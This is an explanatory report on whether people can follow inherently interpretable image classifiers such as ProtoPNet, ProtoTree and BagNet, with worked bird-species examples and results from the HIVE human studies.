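# Can people follow how interpretable image classifiers decide?

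## What it means to follow an image classifier from pixels to label

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the name of a bird species. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the millions of settings in these operations, using many labelled photos, until the network's labels are mostly correct. Nobody can tell from these settings why a given photo received its label. Some researchers therefore try to build classifiers that people can follow. One kind compares parts of a new photo with stored pieces of old ones. Another detects properties that people have names for, such as a striped breast, and uses them to choose the label. Experiments can test whether people can follow these models, but the results depend a good deal on how the experimenter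 defines "follow".

### The decision chain

An image classifier receives a photo of a small yellow bird with a black mask across its eyes. The photo is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. At a common size of 224 by 224 pixels, it contains 150,528 numbers. A neural network condenses these into a much shorter list called the feature vector. Each entry, called a feature, is a number that rises when some pattern is present in the photo. Many networks compute one such vector for every cell of a coarse grid over the photo, so each vector corresponds to a small region, or patch, such as the head, part of a wing or a piece of branch.

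The last stage turns features into evidence for each species, or class. The classifier stores a weight for each pair of feature and class, a number that sets how much the feature counts for or against that class. To get a class's total score, its logit, the classifier multiplies each feature by its weight for that class and adds up the results. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The whole path, from pixels to features to evidence for each class to label, is the decision chain.

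An invented classifier with four features and three species shows the arithmetic. All its weights are one or zero.

| Feature | Value in this photo | Common yellowthroat | Yellow warbler | Song sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black mask | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow throat | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Streaked breast | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brown crown | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Logit** | | **1.7** | **1.2** | **0.5** |

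The label is common yellowthroat, with a probability of about 52%, against 32% for the warbler and 16% for the sparrow. Some working classifiers have a last stage of this kind. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) builds on one called the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), in which every weight is zero or one and a class typically has at most five features.

### Built-in and added explanations

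The sums in the table produce the invented classifier's label, so they can also serve as its explanation. A model like this is called an inherently interpretable classifier. A post-hoc explanation instead uses a separate method to explain the decision of a finished model. A common example is the saliency map, a heatmap over the photo that marks the regions that most influenced the label.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for building the explanation into the model, for decisions such as bail, parole and medical diagnosis. A post-hoc explanation must be wrong on some inputs, because one that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, and the user does not know which inputs those are. Even an explanation that reproduces most of the model's predictions can misdescribe how the model makes them.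 Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history alone. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, and its "explanation" would name a factor that the original never used. Rudin also objects that saliency maps show where in the image the network finds its evidence but not what it does with that evidence. For one photo of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

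Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to the usual objection. She points to a list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, that predicted re-arrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. More generally, many models usually fit a finite dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple.

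This evidence is strongest for tables of data whose columns already mean something. A pixel has no such meaning, and Rudin acknowledges that interpretability has no clear definition for images and that using only a few pixels would make no sense. The proposal for images is to copy how experts explain a visual judgement, which is to point to parts of the picture and say why they matter. Later results on accuracy are fairly favourable to the argument. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, notes several studies in which models that compare images with stored examples matched black-box models on the studies' own benchmarks, although they were more complicated to design and train.

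Another objection concerns the word "inherently". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that inherent interpretability is only a claim until somebody verifies it. They cite language models, where researchers treated attention weights (numbers that set how much each word contributes to an internal calculation) as built-in explanations until later tests cast doubt on them. The dispute is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model will lose something. One common test erases the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the decision changes. Such tests rest on differing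 assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### Simulating a model and understanding its parts

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates several properties that have all been called "interpretable." Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's settings and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A model is decomposable if each input, setting and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably settles on a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by all three properties.

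Even a simple model can have one of these properties without another. A weighted sum over thousands of inputs may be decomposable but have too many terms for anyone to hold in mind. A short sum over obscure, heavily processed inputs is easy to calculate but hard to make sense of. Anyone can simulate the last stage of the bird classifier with a pencil, but the network that turns 150,528 numbers into four features requires far too much calculation to do by hand. Decomposability also requires the inputs themselves to be interpretable, and the table meets this condition only if "black mask" really measures a black mask.

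Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned such ideas into experiments. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Most later work uses "simulatability" in this behavioural sense, to mean how well a person can predict the model's output, as does the rest of this report. In counterfactual simulation, which deals with changed inputs, Doshi-Velez and Kim would ask people what must change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead changed the inputs themselves and asked people to predict the new output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) follows that version.

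Doshi-Velez and Kim also rank evaluations by how close they come to real use:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts the explanation before the people who would use it, on their own task, for example doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task that keeps the essentials.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a stand-in, such as the number of features per class.

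A stand-in for human understanding needs evidence from people to support it, and for image classifiers the obvious candidates have weak support. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a stored example can contain far more information than a single feature, so people may not be able to handle similar numbers of each. A simple count would still give five image patches and five named properties the same score.

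### Three abilities that can come apart

A study can measure whether a person understands each step, can predict the model's label, and can judge whether that label is right. Measuring one of these does not substitute for measuring the others, as the invented classifier shows.

Suppose the classifier receives a second photo of a common yellowthroat, this time in shade, with twig shadows across its breast. The mask feature drops to 0.4 and the streak feature rises to 0.6, while the throat and crown features stay the same. The logits are now 1.3 for the yellowthroat, 1.5 for the yellow warbler and 0.8 for the sparrow, so the classifier wrongly labels the bird a yellow warbler.

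An experienced birdwatcher sees at once that the label "yellow warbler" is wrong, but would have predicted that the classifier would answer "yellowthroat", because that is what the bird is. A novice who has studied a dozen earlier decisions and noticed that the classifier counts shadows as streaks correctly predicts "yellow warbler", but accepts the label as true because they know nothing about birds. A third person, given the full table with the feature names blanked out, adds up the columns correctly without knowing what any of the numbers measure.

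Someone may also understand single steps without being able to combine them. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) note in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that people may learn a few links between a hotel review classifier's inputs and outputs without seeing how everything adds up to a prediction. They therefore asked participants to edit reviews to lower the model's confidence, as well as to guess its output. A person with a low simulation score may still understand part of how the model works.

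People can have all three abilities even when an explanation is unfaithful. Yellowthroats often perch among reeds, and the feature called "black mask" might partly respond to reeds. People could then agree with every step, predict the labels and spot most errors even though the explanation gave the wrong cause. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an extreme case, in which a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting errors, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that neither user performance nor human ratings of explanations should count as evidence of faithfulness, which has to be tested on the model itself.

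### The tasks and their chance levels

Much of the work on image classifiers borrows its tasks from *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people. Participants answer a different question in each task.

| Task | What the participant sees | Question | Score by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | One prediction with its explanation | Is the prediction correct? | 50% |
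| Distinction | Explanations for four candidate classes | Which class is correct? | 25% |
| Output prediction | Explanations for four candidate classes | Which class does the model choose? | 25% |

The agreement task resembles ordinary use, in which a person sees one answer and decides whether to rely on it. But explanations tend to persuade people, and a participant who accepts everything scores 100% on the model's correct predictions and 0% on its errors. A result for correct predictions therefore means little without the result for errors. In the distinction task, participants can't accept every explanation because they have to choose one of four. When the model is right, distinction and output prediction have the same answer. The answers differ for the shaded yellowthroat, which the model classifies as a warbler. Researchers can tell only from errors like this one whether people are identifying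 the bird or predicting the model's choice.

An explanation can reveal the answer when people are asked to predict a model's output. If they can see the four logits, they can pick the highest without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal, who worked with text and tables, showed explanations only for practice examples and then tested people on new ones. They also compared each participant's score with that person's score before seeing any explanations, and balanced the model's right and wrong predictions so that guessing the true label would not help. Kim and colleagues left the explanations in view and asked people to choose among them, which is an easier test, so a score from one design does not apply to the other.

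### Why birds, and why without their names

Most of these studies use the same photographs, from a dataset known as CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) presents 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species, with about 60 for most species. Online workers marked the location of 15 body parts in each picture and recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of them a colour, pattern or shape of some part (15 are for belly colour alone). These annotations suit both families of interpretable classifier, because researchers can check image patches against the parts and use the attributes as ready-made named concepts. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its pictures overlap with ImageNet, the large collection on which developers often pre-train their networks. This overlap affects accuracy figures, since a network may already have been trained on some of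 the test photos.

The task is useful for studies with people because it is hard. Wah and colleagues note that some of the species, including many sparrows, are nearly impossible even for expert birdwatchers to tell apart by eye. A lay participant who picks the right species has therefore probably used the explanation, unlike with photos of cats and lorries, which they could identify without it.

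Kim and colleagues also hid the names of the predicted classes, because someone who reads "yellow-headed blackbird" next to a photo can check the head and ignore the explanation. They withheld the true label as well, since a person who relies on a classifier in practice does not have it. They compare scores with chance rather than with a group shown no explanations, because without the names that group would have nothing to base an answer on. Hiding the names makes the task less realistic, since a birdwatcher would have the name, a field guide and years of practice. Kim and colleagues say the ideal study would recruit experts working on their own problem.

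### Why the first stage is harder to read than the last

Designers can make a classifier's last stage readable by fixing its weights at zero or one and capping the number of features per class. No comparable rule makes a feature correspond to a concept such as "black mask". In most inherently interpretable image classifiers, a deep network still computes the features, and ordinary training rewards correct labels regardless of what mixture of patterns the network uses to produce them.

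QPM, the classifier with at most five features per class, shows that the second stage can be easy to follow when the first is not. When Norrenbrock and colleagues trained it on a mixture of bird and car photos, they found single features that responded to both birds and cars. The weights were simple, but a person reading them could not have known which of the two a feature had detected. Norrenbrock and colleagues note that inherently interpretable designs often need post-hoc analysis before anyone can interpret them thoroughly. A typical method collects the photos in which a feature is strongest and leaves a person to guess what they have in common. The explanation of the first stage is then also added after the fact, and is open to the doubts that Rudin raised about explaining black boxes.

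Stronger networks don't seem to help either. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can point to where a feature responds in a new photo and describe what it responds to. People found this harder with four recent general-purpose vision networks than with an older type of network of similar size. A feature with a clear name may also carry information that neither the name nor the marked region shows, a problem known as leakage.

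Designers have two main ways of making the features readable. Concept-based classifiers give each feature a name. The original version did this by training each feature to match human annotations, such as CUB's attributes. Prototype-based classifiers tie each feature to a patch of a training photo, so that a person can compare the patch with part of the image being classified.

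## ProtoPNet: a label from comparisons with training patches

Many prototype-based classifiers descend from ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed it to point to a bird's head or wing and show a known member of the species with the same feature. Its last stage receives only similarity scores between patches of the new photo and stored patches of training photos, so the scores in the explanation are the ones that produced the label. Later critics accepted this and asked what the scores measure and which pixels they come from.

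### From patches to logits

An ordinary neural network first turns the 224 by 224 photo into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with one feature vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers per cell. ProtoPNet also stores prototypes, which are vectors of the same length, ten for each class. It measures the distance *d* between a prototype and each of the 49 feature vectors, and converts each distance into a similarity:

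similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε, typically 0.0001, prevents division by zero. Two identical vectors score about 9.2. A squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7, and the score approaches zero as the vectors move further apart.

The 49 similarities form a coarse map of where the prototype matches the photo. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest value and ignores its position, so a prototype from a bird's black mask gets the same score from an equally strong match on the face or among the reeds. The last stage computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of all the prototypes' scores. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class.

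This invented example shows the whole calculation for two species with two prototypes each. ProtoPNet does not name its prototypes, so the part names are only for the reader.

| Prototype | Smallest d² in the photo | Similarity | Weight for yellowthroat | Weight for warbler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellowthroat, mask | 0.047 | 3.1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Yellowthroat, throat | 0.156 | 2.0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Warbler, breast | 0.100 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 1 |
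| Warbler, face | 0.431 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1 |

- Yellowthroat: 3.1 + 2.0 − 0.5 × (2.4 + 1.2) = 3.3
- Warbler: 2.4 + 1.2 − 0.5 × (3.1 + 2.0) = 1.05

The probabilities are about 90% and 10%.

### How training produces the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the last-stage weights stay at 1 and −0.5 while the network and the prototypes change together to reduce a combined loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

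Cross-entropy penalises wrong labels. The other two terms, the cluster cost and the separation cost, shape the distances:

- Clst = the average, over training images, of the smallest ‖z − p‖² between any patch z of the image and any prototype p of its own class
- Sep = minus the average, over training images, of the smallest ‖z − p‖² between any patch z of the image and any prototype p of another class

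The cluster cost falls when every image has a patch close to some prototype of its species. The separation cost falls when the nearest prototype of another species moves farther from the image's patches. The usual settings are 0.8 for λ₁ and 0.08 for λ₂.

One close prototype is enough to satisfy the cluster cost for an image, and no term rewards a class's ten prototypes for differing from each other. The prototypes are often similar. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a class in which six of the ten mark nearly the same wing pattern, and another in which five mark the background. The paper's design assigns each of the ten to a separate part of the network and penalises matches on the background. It raised accuracy on CUB from 76.1% to 81.7%, and its prototypes covered more of the bird's annotated parts.

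After the first stage a prototype is an abstract vector with no picture attached. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest feature vector from any training photo of its class:

p ← the patch z, among all patches of the class's training images, with the smallest ‖z − p‖

After projection, each prototype corresponds to a real training patch that a person can look at. Chen and colleagues proved that projection cannot change a correct label if the prototypes move only slightly and the top two logits are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, that gap must be about 14 or more, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

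The third stage of training adjusts only the last layer's weights, and pushes the weights that connect each prototype to classes other than its own towards zero. This discourages reasoning such as "it is a warbler because it does not look like a sparrow". With those weights at zero, the logits in the example become 5.1 and 3.6, and the label stays the same.

ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped CUB photos was between 76.1% and 80.2%, depending on the underlying network. This was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than the same network without prototypes, and in two cases it was higher. These figures may be slightly too high, because *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) found that the released code let accuracy on the test photos influence training. The design is still used in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), which also takes the maximum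 over positions and projects prototypes onto training patches.

### Ten patches out of two thousand

For CUB's 200 species, ProtoPNet stores 2,000 prototypes. It makes 98,000 comparisons between patches and prototypes for each photo, and its last stage has 400,000 weights. A reader typically sees the ten prototypes of the predicted class, each with its source photo, a heatmap over the new photo, a similarity score and a weight. Carmichael and colleagues count one score and one weight per prototype. That makes 20 numbers for the evidence in favour of a class and 4,000 for all the evidence that enters its logit.

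Prototypes left out of an explanation can change the classification. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example with two penguin species and five prototypes. One photo matches the "royal beak" prototype with a score of 8, far above the others, and the model classifies it as a royal penguin by 115 points to 47. A second photo has the same beak score, but two emperor prototypes score 6 and 7 instead of 1 and 3, so the model classifies it as an emperor penguin by 137 to 115. An explanation that shows only the strongest prototype is identical for both photos.

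*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) measures how many prototypes an explanation must include to guarantee the label. It adds prototypes in order of similarity until no possible values of the scores left out could change the label. ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average for a CUB photo, with a standard deviation of 218. This test is strict because it also covers combinations of scores that real photos may never produce. Ten prototypes may therefore be a fair summary of most decisions, but a reader cannot derive the label from those ten alone.

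### Similar to the network, different to the eye

The explanation also relies on the reader agreeing that two patches look alike, but the score measures only the distance between their feature vectors. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that the explanation works only if patches look similar to people exactly when the network scores them as similar. They found patches that scored as similar but look different to people, and patches that look similar but scored as different.

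To get a match that no person would accept, they started from photos in which a head prototype correctly matched the bird's head. They calculated small pixel changes that would lower the similarity there and raise it somewhere else, such as on the stomach. No colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. In their examples the network still named the right species, but the head prototype now matched the stomach. They also tried to move the match for any of the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photos. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photos with one underlying network (ResNet-18) and 93.0% with a larger one (ResNet-34).

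To test for the opposite failure, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photos of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files, a change people can barely see, and trained ProtoPNet on these and the unchanged photos of the other species. When they gave the network the uncompressed version of a test photo, the photo's similarity to its best-matching prototype dropped sharply. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 80% on test photos compressed in the same way as the training set, but 45% on the originals. In this case of leakage, the network had evidently learned to use traces of compression as a clue to the species, while its explanations still showed heads and wings.

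The compression experiment is more relevant to ordinary use than the noise experiment. Crafted noise fools almost all neural networks and does not arise by accident, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. Differences in compression can arise by accident, for instance when a medical dataset combines images from several hospitals. The compression problem is also easier to fix. When they compressed half of all training images at random, accuracy became nearly equal on the two test sets (75% and 76%) and the similarities became much steadier, though not completely so. Training on deliberately disturbed images cut the success of the head-on-stomach manipulation to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photos fell by about 20 points.

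In newer networks, patches that are close in feature space can still look different. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, took ProtoViT, a 2024 descendant of ProtoPNet, and replaced its bird prototypes with the closest-matching patches from photos of cars. The model still classified birds with 85% accuracy, and its explanations now compared parts of birds to parts of cars. Nobody would train a bird classifier this way, but the result shows that projection can match a prototype to a patch of something else, because it selects only the nearest available patch in feature space. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that even without manipulation, ProtoPNet's prototypes mostly captured low-level image characteristics instead of the intended object parts. Kim and colleagues, and others after them, ran studies with participants to find out how often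 ordinary matches look wrong to people.

### Where the box goes

Even when a match is sensible, the box drawn to show it can be misleading. Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the photo and draw the smallest box that encloses the top 5% of values. This assumes that a cell at the top left of the map describes only the top left of the photo. But each layer of the network combines neighbouring values, so after many layers a single cell can depend on a very large area, called its receptive field. Carmichael and colleagues calculated that the average receptive field covers about 70% of the photo in one of the networks used for ProtoPNet and 100% in most others. The box makes the evidence appear to come from a small part of the bird, although in most of these networks any pixel in the photo could have affected the score.

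In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues tested whether distant pixels affect the similarity score much. They masked up to 2% of a photo, starting with the pixels that the enlarged map marked as most important, and recorded how much of the score remained. If the map is right, the score should fall sharply. They compared the map with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), a method from *This looks more like that* (2021) that traces a similarity score back through the network's layers to the pixels.

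The enlarged map did worse in every comparison, but the margins varied widely. ProtoTree is a relative of ProtoPNet that arranges its comparisons in a decision tree. On bird photos, it kept an average of 95% of its score when the pixels were chosen using the enlarged map, and 65% when they were chosen using PRP. ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 network kept 71% and 61%. Xu-Darme and colleagues attribute ProtoPNet's smaller gap to its cropped photos, in which the bird fills so much of the frame that even a random box would often hit it.

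A wrong box can also make a model look worse than it is. According to the enlarged map, 52% of the patches that ProtoTree matched in test photos lay almost entirely on the background, which would suggest that it recognised birds by their surroundings. With PRP, the figure was 0.5%. But even with PRP, 17% of the patches matched by one version of ProtoPNet were on the background. Chen and colleagues had proposed pruning background prototypes automatically, but *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* found that this did not consistently remove them.

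PRP also suggests that the part of the photo that matters is much smaller than the receptive field. With ResNet-50, masking less than 2% of the photo removed over four fifths of a ProtoPNet prototype's score. With VGG19, another network, it took about 7%. This makes the original idea of a local match more plausible, but readers now need a post-hoc method to find the location, even though ProtoPNet's main appeal was that it didn't require one.

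Carmichael and colleagues changed the model instead. Their PixPNet stops the underlying network at an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller, and marks exactly the region that each feature can depend on. To test the marking, they started with a random image and restored the photo's pixels in order of marked importance. The fewer pixels it took to recover the original similarity, the better the map.

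| Underlying network | Average receptive field | Accuracy on CUB | Pixels restored, exact map | Pixels restored, enlarged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, stopped early | 10% | 75.3% | 13% | 84% |
| VGG16 | 53% | 79.8% | 32% | 56% |
| VGG19 | 70% | 80.1% | 43% | 93% |

Using a truly small region lowers classification accuracy by about five points. The versions that classify more accurately have boxes that correctly show the region used, but these cover half the photo or more, which is too large to pick out a bird part. A precise location also doesn't make a prototype meaningful. In Lin and Wright's comparison, PixPNet's prototypes matched annotated bird parts least well of all the models, scoring 0.25 against 0.44 for ProtoPNet.

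Other methods keep the network but change how it is trained. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) measures how much the similarity map shifts when the image changes, and reduces the shift by adding a loss term and masking parts of the training images. The problem has become more pressing with vision transformers, because their attention layers mix information from all patches. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) restricts each piece of evidence to the patches that receive credit for it.

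### Shorter explanations

The length of the explanation has been easier to fix. PixPNet drops the last-stage weights and adds up the ten similarities of each class, which reduces Carmichael and colleagues' count from 4,000 numbers to 10. PIP-Net, a 2023 design, allows no negative weights and sets most of the others to zero. Soria and colleagues found in 2026 that an average of 18 of its prototypes were enough to guarantee a CUB label, compared with 314 for ProtoPNet. But PIP-Net's prototypes are not necessarily clearer. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), some respond to several unrelated visual concepts, and a user who looks at the ten strongest patches cannot tell what they have in common. The paper proposes splitting each of these into separate prototypes.

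*ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) still stores ten prototypes per class, but only the best match counts towards the class's logit. In one example, a photo scores 4.99 against its best Laysan albatross prototype and 1.92 against its best western gull prototype. After weighting, these scores become logits of 15.89 and 5.11. The explanation for each species is a single pair of pictures. ProtoSolo was more accurate than ProtoPNet on a dataset of car models (89.5% against 86.1%) but less accurate on CUB (74.9% against 79.2%), perhaps because similar species differ in more than one place.

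The shorter explanation also changes what "looks like" means. When Peng and colleagues applied the best-match rule to ordinary ProtoPNet, accuracy on CUB fell to 72.4%. They recovered part of the loss by comparing whole feature maps instead of patches. A feature map contains the values of one feature across all 49 cells, so a ProtoSolo prototype records where in the frame that feature was strong. The score uses the best match among all 64 feature maps of the new photo, even if that map belongs to a different feature from the prototype's. A high score can therefore mean that two different features were strong in the same places, which is a much weaker claim than that two wings look alike.

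Peng and colleagues also omit projection, which they found unnecessary because the trained prototypes already lay close to real training features. The average distance was only 0.01 for ProtoSolo. It was 1.36 when they omitted projection from ProtoPNet, and two vectors that far apart score only about 0.4 on the similarity formula. Omitting projection raised ProtoPNet's accuracy slightly on birds and by almost four points on cars, but the displayed patch would then poorly represent the vector the model uses. They equate cognitive complexity with the number of prototypes per class, and did not test the explanations on people.

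## HIVE: four kinds of explanation tested on 950 people

HIVE tests explanations by giving people tasks with right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies of 50 people each and compared heatmaps with prototypes on the same tasks. They tested three inherently interpretable image classifiers, ProtoPNet, BagNet and ProtoTree, and added GradCAM, a post-hoc method, for comparison. As far as they knew, nobody had tested those three on people before or compared such different forms of explanation. Developers of inherently interpretable classifiers used to support their claims with accuracy figures and a few attractive example explanations. Early studies that tested heatmaps on people mostly asked which explanation seemed more reasonable or which model seemed more trustworthy.

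### GradCAM, BagNet and ProtoTree

GradCAM produces a heatmap for any class from a finished network, without retraining it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last layer that still keeps its values in a grid over the photo. Each feature has its own map in this layer. For a chosen class, GradCAM calculates how much the logit would rise if each value in a feature's map rose slightly, and averages the results into one weight for that feature. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

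heatmap = max(0, weight₁ × map₁ + weight₂ × map₂ + …)

The bright areas are the parts of the image that support the class. In an earlier study by Selvaraju and colleagues, a more detailed version of these heatmaps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same label.

BagNet also produces heatmaps, but they are part of its own calculation. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, restricted an ordinary network so that each of its feature vectors depends only on a small square of the photo, 33 by 33 pixels in the largest version. A weighted sum turns the features of each square into evidence for every class, and the average over all squares is the logit. In this invented example, a photo has just four squares and there are two candidate species:

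| Square | Evidence for yellowthroat | Evidence for warbler |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 6 | 1 |
| Throat | 4 | 4 |
| Wing | 1 | 2 |
| Branch | −1 | 1 |
| **Average (logit)** | **2.5** | **2.0** |

The label is yellowthroat. The heatmap for each species shows the numbers from its column at the positions of the squares, so the model predicts the species with the most evidence in its heatmap. A BagNet square contains every pixel that affected its evidence, whereas distant pixels can influence a ProtoPNet match without appearing in its box.

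The positions of the squares make no difference to the logit. Brendel and Bethge note that a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a normal photo of a bicycle. BagNet is still fairly accurate. The correct label was among its five highest-scoring labels for 87.6% of ImageNet photos. Its heatmaps can also show odd reasons for a label. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photos were holding up the fish.

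ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, give each branching point, or node, one prototype. As in ProtoPNet, the model finds the patch closest to the prototype, but it converts the distance *d* into a similarity with a simpler formula:

similarity = exp(−d)

Identical vectors score 1, and the score falls towards zero as the distance grows. The photo goes to the right branch ("present") with a weight equal to the similarity, and to the left branch ("absent") with the remaining weight. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, a bird is identified as a scarlet tanager because a red chest and a black wing are present and a black stripe near the eye is absent. With invented distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5, the similarities are 0.82, 0.67 and 0.22. The path then has a weight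 of 0.82 × 0.67 × (1 − 0.22), or about 0.43.

During training, the endpoints of all paths contribute to the prediction in proportion to their weights. To explain a decision, ProtoTree can instead follow a single path, turning right whenever the similarity exceeds 0.5. This shortcut gave the same label as the full calculation for 98.7% of CUB test photos, and the paths averaged about eight nodes. Nauta and colleagues removed nodes that led to uninformative endpoints, which left about 202 prototypes for the 200 species, a tenth of ProtoPNet's number.

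They called the resulting model "fully simulatable" and suggested that a person could print out the whole tree. But they acknowledged that it was not always clear why the model rated a photo as similar to a prototype. A person who judges one similarity differently from the model may take the wrong branch and arrive at another species, even if they understand the tree well.

### What the participants saw

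Kim and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The typical participant had heard of machine learning or knew the basics. Studies of the two heatmap methods took about seven minutes on average, compared with ten for ProtoTree and almost fourteen for ProtoPNet. Before starting, each participant read a description of the method in everyday language and saw one correct and one incorrect prediction. The studies hid the names of the predicted species, as the tasks required.

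In pilot studies, the full prototype explanations proved too complicated. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues removed ProtoPNet's heatmaps, similarity scores, weights and class totals, and kept only the prototypes, their source photos and the matching regions of the new photo. They also shuffled the prototypes, which ProtoPNet lists from most to least similar, so that participants would rate each match themselves on a scale from 1 to 4.

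Participants therefore could not work out the logits as in the yellowthroat example and had to judge by eye which species had the most convincing matches. This was still a lot of work, because the model had 1,669 prototypes after pruning, or about eight per species. A participant who compared four species for each of four photos had to rate roughly 130 matches.

Kim and colleagues shortened ProtoTree much more. They describe a tree with 511 decision nodes and up to ten steps. A full nine-level tree has exactly 511 nodes, so this may be the size before the pruning that left about 202 prototypes. Participants saw the model's path down to the last two nodes, without the similarity scores. They then decided whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present in the photo, and their answers led to one of four species.

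The tasks also differed in which photos they included. For the two heatmap methods, participants saw five photos that the model had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. In the distinction task, each photo came with four heatmaps on a common colour scale, so that classes with stronger evidence looked stronger. When the model was wrong, one heatmap was for the true species and the other three were for the classes with the highest logits. In the distinction task for the other two methods, ProtoPNet participants saw four photos and ProtoTree participants saw ten, all correctly classified.

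### Choosing among four species

The table gives the average scores on CUB. Guessing would give 25% in every column.

| Explanation | Picked the correct species, model right | Picked the correct species, model wrong | Picked the model's choice, model right | Picked the model's choice, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
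| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

When the model was right, people did better than chance with all four explanations. They did best with GradCAM, the post-hoc method, ahead of the three classifiers designed to be interpretable. But this result is weak evidence that people could recognise a correct answer. When the model was wrong, people using GradCAM picked the true species about as often as by guessing, yet they still identified the model's choice more than half the time. They seem to have chosen the species with the strongest heatmap, which was the true one only when the model was right.

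BagNet's scores are more surprising because participants could have found its choice with a simple rule, which was to pick the heatmap with the most evidence. They identified its choice for only 50.4% of the photos it classified correctly and 30.0% of those it got wrong. Fifty people could easily have reached the second figure by guessing. Kim and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps for the leading classes look alike to people. The rule is also harder to apply to colours than to numbers, because a viewer has to weigh a small intense spot against a larger pale area and subtract the evidence against the class.

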